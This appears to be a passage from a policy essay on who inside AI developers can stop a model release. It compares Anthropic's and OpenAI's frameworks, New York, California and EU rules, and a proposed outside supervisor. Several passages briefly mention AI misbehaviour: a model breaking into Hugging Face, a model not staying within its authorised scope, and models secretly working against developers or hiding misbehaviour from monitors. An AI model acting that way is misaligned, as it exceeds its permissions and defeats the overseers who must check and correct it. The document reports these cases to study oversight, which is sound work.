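If a company punishes its inspector whenever an approved model does harm, the inspector can stay safe by approving nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a model is faulty, given everything the inspector knows. Let *A* be what the inspector personally loses by approving a faulty model, and *B* what they lose by holding a sound one. Their expected loss is *p* × *A* if they approve the model and (1 − *p*) × *B* if they hold it. An inspector who considers only these losses will therefore hold the release when:

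*p* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Suppose releasing a faulty model does nine times as much harm as holding a sound one. A hold is then worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10%. But if the inspector's penalty for approving a faulty model is 99 times the penalty for holding a sound one, the inspector will hold any release with a risk above 1%. If angering the product team by holding a sound model hurts the inspector as much as approving a faulty one, they will approve anything with a risk below 50%. Heavier penalties for approving faulty models can therefore correct an inspector who is too lenient, but they can also make an inspector hold too many releases.

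The usual answer is to judge the inspection rather than its outcome. The company would penalise a careless inspection whether it led to an approval or a refusal, and would not penalise a careful one even if the model later did harm. Inspectors could no longer protect themselves by refusing every model, because they would have to justify each refusal.

Research supports this approach, with some qualifications. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability produces careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People need to know that they will have to justify a judgement before they form it, because those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they reached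 the judgement. It also helps if they do not know the audience's view, because they tend to adopt it if they do.

Holding inspectors accountable for their process may help less when the task is complex. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece counted separately, but not when the pieces had to be interpreted together. Much of an AI inspection requires interpreting evidence together. A high score on a hacking test, for example, is more worrying if the model can reach the internet. Process accountability might therefore make an inspector more thorough without improving the final judgement.

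Knowing the outcome may also make it hard to judge the process fairly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions, many of them medical, and told them how each had turned out. People rated the same reasoning as worse when the result was bad. A board that reviews an inspector after a disaster will probably do the same. An auditor could reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of approvals and refusals soon after the inspector makes them, before anyone knows which were right. The company could also plant faults in some test results to see whether the inspector finds them, which would measure outcomes without waiting for an accident.

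### Who hears the explanation

Who an inspector reports to can distort the inspector's judgement as much as the choice of penalty. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate. An inspector who reports to the head of product knows what that person wants to hear. Reporting to a board committee with its own technical advice, or to an outside supervisor, would be better, as long as neither made its hopes for the launch date obvious.

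Whoever overrides a hold should answer for the release. The wording of section 110(c) fits this case well. A mine examiner who reports a hazard has not authorised anyone to work near it, but a manager who reads the report and sends miners in may have done so knowingly. An AI developer could apply the same principle by having whoever overrides the inspector sign as the release's decision owner. The inspector would still answer for the quality of the examination and for reporting the fault clearly, but not for a decision they opposed.

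This protects the inspector only if objecting is safe. Some AI statutes now protect employees who report dangers, and under the British regime regulators can penalise a chief executive who threatens such protection. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's complaint.

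## Which roles at AI developers already meet these conditions

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published frameworks describe a role that meets every condition for a pre-release inspector. Anthropic comes closest, with a designated officer who approves release decisions together with the chief executive, but its policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. OpenAI is clearer about who decides, but the committee that assesses its models can only advise.

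### The frameworks compared

| Developer and role | Document | Person named? | Duties written? | May hold a release? | Who may override? | What follows from neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Post only | Yes | Shares approval with chief executive; power to refuse alone not stated | Not stated | Corrective action; personal penalty not stated |
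| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No | Yes | No, only advises | Chief executive or a designated person decides; board may reverse | Corrective action; personal penalty not stated |
| OpenAI: the companies responsible under US and EU rules | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | No, two companies | For the companies only | No release if risk is too high; who decides not stated | Not stated | Plan to correct breaches of the EU code; personal penalty not stated |
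| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not stated" means that the document is silent. "Not checked" leaves open what the framework provides.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all seven developers have at least set capability thresholds, and that xAI relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of risk. But a company can set a threshold without giving anyone the duty to apply it.

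*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies in December 2025 on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The criteria include whether a company assigns owners to its risks and whether it has rules for go/no-go decisions. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%.

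These totals don't reliably show whether a company has an inspector, because a company can earn points for its tests without anyone being responsible for the risk. They are also dated, because Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force that December, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

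Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the latest in its changelog, describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as "a designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy, decides what unclear passages mean, and proposes changes.

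This goes well beyond the imaginary evaluation lead's job description. Someone whose job includes proposing changes to the policy almost certainly knows about it, even though publishing a policy isn't the same as notifying a particular person, as the Halmar case showed.

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was taking over as the officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The policy does not name the officer, so it does not show whether Kaplan still holds the post. A co-founder has the technical knowledge for the job and is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee. But he also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer helps to lead the research that produces the models. That combination would be hard to defend under the American nuclear rule on independence from cost and schedule.

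#### Whether the officer can stop a release

The policy describes the officer's power most fully in its procedure for Risk Reports. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They must promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect members of the board.

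The natural reading is that the chief executive and the officer must both approve a release, so the officer could block one by withholding approval. However, Anthropic does not say this explicitly or say what happens if they disagree. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is closer to an adviser.

The timing is a bigger weakness. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. The report covers the models already public on a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The joint approval can therefore come after people outside the company have begun using a model. A Qualified Person, by contrast, certifies each batch of medicine before anyone can buy it.

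For a release between two reports, the officer has only the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require the officer to sign that analysis.

The officer can force Anthropic to show its reasoning to outside reviewers without the chief executive's agreement, although this does not stop a release. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers models above a certain level of ability and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide alone that the omissions are that serious.

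The policy also does not require the officer to examine a model personally. The experts who draft the report do most of what an inspector would do, and the officer and the chief executive share the decision owner's job. The officer also hears complaints about compliance, which is closer to an auditor's work. Someone with all these duties knows a great deal about the company's safety work but may have to investigate a complaint about a decision they approved.

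#### From a promise to pause to a judgement about competitors

Anthropic created the officer's post in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined levels of ability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The officer therefore had to answer the fairly definite question of whether the required protections existed.

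The question became less definite even before 2026. Version 2.0, from October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the next threshold. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive already made the final decision together. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic said that if it could not introduce the required protections immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

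Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop one. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

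"Highly capable" here refers only to the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but could not automate research would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic does plan to maintain its existing protections against such weapons. Since version 3.1, from April 2026, it has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

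Suppose the officer finds that a new model has crossed the research threshold and that its protections are incomplete. Under the 2023 policy, the officer could have cited the missing protections and the promise to pause. Under version 3.4, the officer must also consider how close competitors are. If a rival with weak safeguards is likely to have a similar model within two months, neither commitment to delay clearly applies. The officer can still refuse to approve the release, but has to rely on personal judgement against a chief executive who can cite the competition.

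Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. This is a good argument for letting the decision owner consider rivals, but a weaker one for letting the inspector do so, because a competitor's recklessness does not make Anthropic's own model any safer.

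Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to state how much risk remains in absolute terms, even if Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so the officer and the chief executive cannot rely on that argument by themselves.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. It does not require its board to approve the adjustment beforehand.

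The standard that Anthropic's officer applies also changes often, with five versions issued between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose the changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Involving the officer is useful because the person who applies a rule is likely to notice when it makes no sense. But an officer under pressure could also propose a softer rule when a model fails the existing one. The public changelog would at least make such a change visible.

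#### What the officer answers for

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, employees must also be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

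These are useful for finding out that something has gone wrong. But Anthropic promises only "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms a breach, and does not say what would happen to an officer who approved a report without reading it.

Anthropic's own review in 2024 gives some idea of what corrective action can mean. The company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal, began tracking the gaps in its tests, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such small failures, but the published account describes them as the company's and does not identify anyone whose duty was to prevent them.

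Anthropic could turn this post into something close to a pre-release inspector with a short amendment:

> Before we first release a model, the Responsible Scaling Officer must examine it and sign a statement of what they found. We may not release the model without that signature. If the chief executive disagrees with a refusal, only the board may override the refusal, and the board must first answer the officer's reasons in writing. The officer may not hold another post in research or product.

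The last sentence would probably meet the most resistance, because it would rule out someone like Kaplan unless he gave up his other job.

### OpenAI's advisory group and safety leads

OpenAI identifies its decision owner more clearly than Anthropic does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that the chief executive, or a designee, makes every final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. An outsider therefore knows whom to ask about a release, if the company discloses whether the chief executive has designated someone else.

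The Safety Advisory Group does the work closest to inspection, and may ask for further tests before it makes a recommendation. But OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, and the framework specifically denies the group the power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group should also try to make its recommendations as undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

The company's leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, and expects that post to rotate. Rotation brings in new views and makes members less likely to grow too comfortable with the teams they review. But it also makes it easy for leaders to drop a member who objects too often, by letting their term expire.

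The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This could matter as much as a recommendation, because a model outside the framework may reach customers without the group examining it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science. The company said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until it had dealt with safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse the leadership's decisions.

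Kolter is therefore a named person who shares a real power to hold a release. His committee would be a good place to hear a dispute between an inspector and the chief executive. But a board committee works mainly from reports, and OpenAI described this one as overseeing major releases in its update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, February 2025). Its members cannot read hundreds of transcripts for a model that ships three weeks after the last one. They have no particular reason to use their power unless an employee has found a fault and told them about it.

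#### Changes in 2026

The people and teams below the board changed repeatedly during 2026. In July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. An executive with both roles can make researchers fix a problem early, which a separate head of safety might struggle to do. But when a test threatens the research schedule, the same executive is responsible for both the test and the schedule.

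In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, outsiders could not tell who was now responsible for the team's work. OpenAI's published documents do not make this clear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the Head of Safety Systems and Head of Preparedness only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document.

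OpenAI explained its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework the same month. Most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which requires about 20% extra computing. It had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

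Somebody had to judge whether the model was capable enough to need monitoring. A notice of duties could assign this decision to a particular person and require them to record their reasons.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. It too does not identify who carries out the review. It says the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the April 2025 framework the group receives a report on every covered model. This difference may only reflect the looser wording of a blog post, but the rewritten framework will need to state which rule applies.

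Public statements by safety leads do not fill this gap. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, identifies the standard the model missed but not who decided to hold it back. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it, or only announced it.

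#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shortly before 9 October 2026. Their work was close to inspection, though they were not inspectors. Wang had helped lead the programme that writes structured safety arguments, Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

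OpenAI gave a different account. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and never dismisses anyone for that. OpenAI keeps most details of employment cases private, so outsiders cannot establish which account is correct.

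Whichever side was right, they disagree about whether the rules were clear, and people who examine AI models often need to discuss sensitive findings with outside experts. An inspector's written notice should therefore state which information the inspector may share, with whom, and who can give permission. Requiring the company to justify a dismissal to a board committee, as suggested earlier, would also help it show that it had a good reason.

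### Roles that only resemble an inspector

A red-team lead is probably the employee outsiders would most easily mistake for an inspector. The lead's team attacks the model and reports what worked. Anthropic wants its internal red team to get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bounty programme combined. A team that good would give an inspector excellent evidence. But the lead is still a tester unless the company also asks them to decide whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.

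Heads of policy and of platform safety have a different job. OpenAI's platform safety teams write the rules for customers, monitor how people use the models, and enforce those rules. This work mostly begins once a model is available. It can reveal that an earlier approval was mistaken, so an inspector should see the results, but managing it does not amount to examining the next model.

Advisory councils have the opposite problem, because they may consider the right question without any member having a personal duty to answer it. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. If three groups share that responsibility, each can assume that another has looked at a particular model.

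The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November come closer to real inspection. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from the research organisation Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether the company's training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect it. They will see unreleased models, training data and behaviour that the monitors have flagged.

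Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The assessors also concentrate on training and internal use and cannot stop a release, and Apollo will leave after four months.

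Anthropic's external reviewers would have more independence but less time. Neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of organisation. The reviewers receive each Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it, so the company can make its decision before they finish. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review first, which would at least let the board see a critical finding before it considers the report.

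## What laws, codes and proposals ask of developers

In December 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring AI developers to put senior staff in charge of complying with it. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed this requirement. The other main rules for frontier developers also focus on processes and disclosure, and mostly let the company decide which employee, if any, can stop a release.

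### New York's deleted clause

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the December version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. That version required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Among other things, the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

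This clause would not have created an inspector by itself. A company could have designated several executives without dividing the work among them, and the Act did not require it to publish their names or to let them hold back a release. The Act did not mention notice either, although a court that followed *Gerosa* might have read "designate" as requiring it.

However, another clause prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons. The people responsible for compliance would therefore have had to keep such a model from customers. An executive who thought a model was too dangerous could have told the chief executive that releasing it was illegal. If the company released it anyway, the attorney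 general could have asked a court for an injunction.

The amendment, Senate Bill 8828, repealed all of this. The official text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes in detail how it handles ten matters. These include "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could satisfy both requirements by describing a committee that meets before each launch, without making any member responsible for the result.

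The amendment also removed the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The only people a developer must identify to the state are certain owners and three contacts who receive official inquiries.

The new text helps supporters of inspectors in one way, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a company wrote in its framework that no model may be released without its inspector's signature, and then released one without it, the company would be breaking the law. It could delete the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. However, a cautious company lawyer may advise against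 making the promise because it would be enforceable.

The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it, including further publication requirements. The office could perhaps require each developer to disclose publicly who approves its releases, but it probably could not restore a ban that the legislature has repealed.

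#### Why the clause disappeared

The amendment's findings include praise for transparency but no explanation for the deletion. The closest thing to an official reason is in Hochul's approval message, where she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair criticism of a phrase like "senior personnel", but "internal governance practices" is even less specific.

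It seems more likely that the clause disappeared because negotiators started from a different text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, which has no designation clause. Legislators then bargained for additions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the closer match with California because companies would face fewer differences between states. These reasons for copying California's law as a whole include no argument against designating someone.

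An earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), printed in March of that year, went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The auditor had to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the lead auditor had to sign the results. Assessing "empowerment" would have required an outsider to check whether the designated people could do their job. The draft also protected employees who reported dangers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the audit and these protections as part of the law Hochul signed in December, but the December text contains neither, so legislators must have removed them before she signed it.

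### California, Europe and elsewhere

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to hire an outside auditor every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CIO Dive reports that one of his objections was that it failed to address smaller developers. A law could meet that objection by changing which companies it covers, while keeping the designation clause.

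Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, the California law Governor Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report serious incidents. It does not require an audit or prohibit dangerous releases. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

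SB 53 would still protect an inspector better than New York's amended RAISE Act does. It forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks if their job is to assess or manage the risk of a critical safety incident. That describes an inspector's job well. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Cooley points out that the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

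The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about who does what inside a company. Under its Commitment 8, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a developer can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by dividing it as follows:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
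- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or products.
- A chief audit executive, or someone similar, assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

The monitoring executive is the closest to an inspector. The job includes conducting risk assessments, and a chief science officer could not hold it because of the rule against running research. Management must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But this division of responsibilities is only one acceptable way to comply with the Code, so a company may choose another.

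The Code does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release. The company as a whole undertakes to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must report to the EU's AI Office how it made the decision, which would at least let officials ask who made it. However, the company may submit this report on the day it puts the model on the market, and in some cases may send only an interim version by then. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that does not comply. This power is useful after a bad release, but providers do not need the Commission's approval to launch.

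China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to appoint someone responsible for network security. The country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms make the provider responsible for algorithm security and require it to employ suitable specialists. The 2022 rules do not themselves require a named individual to approve an algorithm before launch.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor's warning would face criticism but no legal penalty under the accord.

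| Measure | Status | Designated person? | Required process | Outside auditor? | Who may stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes, senior personnel | Safety protocol | Yes, yearly | A court |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Replaced, March 2026 | Yes, senior personnel | Safety protocol | No | A court |
| RAISE Act as amended | Effective 1 January 2027 | No, only contacts | Published framework | No | Nobody specified |
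| California SB 53 | Effective since January 2026 | No | Published framework | No | Nobody specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Roles, including a separate monitoring executive | Full risk assessment before release | Outside evaluators in most cases | The company itself |

### A supervisor who can stop a release

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes an outside supervisor who can stop some decisions, a power that these measures leave out. It also proposes named decision owners and two published clocks, one for building a system and one for checking it.

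Rosenbacke and colleagues would also accept a developer's answer to the question in their title only if it names a person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. The number they care most about is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Frequent stops could mean that the supervisor is alert or that the company's earlier work is poor. A developer could comply with New York's amended law without supplying any of these four things.

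The supervisor's power would cover a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. In an emergency the supervisor could impose a short stop that only the independent body could extend. The company would have the right to a fast appeal, and the supervisor would have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop.

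The independent body is the least developed part of the plan. Under its proposed terms, five to seven members would judge whether companies have answered the question properly. Its power would be to expose a company that goes ahead without an answer, and it would not inspect models or certify their safety. Yet it would also have to decide whether an emergency stop should continue, which it could hardly do without technical knowledge of the model. Either the body needs more expertise and authority than its terms provide, or someone else must decide these cases. Funding could also be difficult, because no contributor may provide more than 20% of the money and the body would therefore need at least five contributors.

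Rosenbacke and colleagues support their plan with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and argue that almost all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and a list of safeguards that survived cannot show how many similar rules started small and failed. They acknowledge that the comparisons do not prove the plan would work for AI, and they disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

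### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan omits what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank does not decide whether to keep paying its supervisor, and it knows which measures will follow if it ignores a question or a warning. Ultimately, the supervisor can, for example, freeze a product or block a dividend.

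Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI are far less than permanent access, but they could still make a designated inspector more effective. If Apollo found two weeks before a launch that a model conceals its misbehaviour from monitors, it could tell the company and publish the finding later. An inspector with the power to hold the release could act on it immediately, and would find it harder to ignore evidence that the public will eventually read.

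This arrangement divides the work sensibly if evaluators can take findings straight to the inspector. If they must report through the research managers whose model they are examining, those managers could delay the findings until after the launch.

### Auditors, liability and licences

Some people would rather rely on outside pressure than on an employee the company pays. An outside auditor can compare several developers and can write an unwelcome report without damaging their own career inside any of them. A yearly audit would also catch problems that no single release reveals, such as a company repeatedly shortening its tests.

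If a developer releases a model every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, a yearly auditor would see nearly all of the models after customers did. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also avoid offending it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron, approved its accounts and collapsed along with it. The audit in New York's March 2025 draft was a better use of an outsider because it would have supplemented a designated person, by checking whether the people inside the company had enough power to do their jobs.

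Liability lets developers, rather than legislators, choose the precautions. A developer that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution, whether that is an inspector, better tests or a delayed launch. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a company that expects to pay in full should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

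This reasoning fails for the largest disasters. If the damage could reach $500 billion and the company could pay only $50 billion, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so it would take too few precautions. Victims may also struggle to prove that the model, rather than the person who misused it, caused the harm. New York's amended law does not give them a new right to sue, although it preserves their existing rights. Liability could still lead a company to appoint an inspector, since an insurer that might have to pay for a disaster could demand one as a condition of cover.

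A licence can prevent a release before anyone is harmed. From January, New York will have a very weak form of licence, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

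A licensing system would need officials who understand the models. When the Commission published its Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more such officials. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and said the office would have to change how it recruits to attract them. Until regulators have that expertise, they will depend on what developers tell them. They would therefore benefit from a named person inside each company who must answer their questions and risks a penalty for answering falsely.

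### The cost of going first

The main objection to a binding hold is that it penalises the first developer to adopt one. If a careful company holds a model while its rivals release theirs, it may lose customers, revenue and researchers, and the public still faces the rivals' models. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this argument. They add that investors increase the pressure, citing an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Much of that money is committed over years, and a delayed model would bring in less revenue to meet those commitments.

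Under the illustrative figures used earlier, an inspector at a company with 20 releases a year, two of them faulty, would hold about 2.8, including mistaken holds. If nobody could override these holds and each lasted three weeks, the company would lose about eight weeks of launch time over the year, spread across at most three models. Most launches would go ahead on schedule. But if a rival releases a new model every three weeks, each hold could leave the careful company one model behind, and a hold on its flagship would harm it much more than a hold on a minor update.

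The objection is stronger against stopping a training run, because that delays every later model built on it. It is weak against the other parts of the inspector's role. Assigning the duty to an employee in writing and recording what they find take little effort and reveal nothing about how a model works, so the objection gives a company little reason to refuse either step.

Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their plan around this difference. A developer would start by publishing who holds which powers, its two clocks, and a rule for what it must check before the next step. It can do all of this alone. The binding stops would come later, in a contract that takes effect only when a set number of developers have signed it, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Suppose five companies lead the field and the contract requires four signatures. The first to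 sign isn't bound until three others join, so going first is no longer a disadvantage.

The fifth company could still profit from staying out, and if only three sign, nothing happens. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and investors will favour developers that can show who checked a model and who could have stopped it. A hospital, for example, might prefer such a developer because it will have to defend its use of the model to patients. They concede that if buyers do not care, the first company bears the expense of its caution and gets nothing in return. They also expect a company facing a halt to years of work to consider withdrawing from the contract or moving the work abroad, so they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

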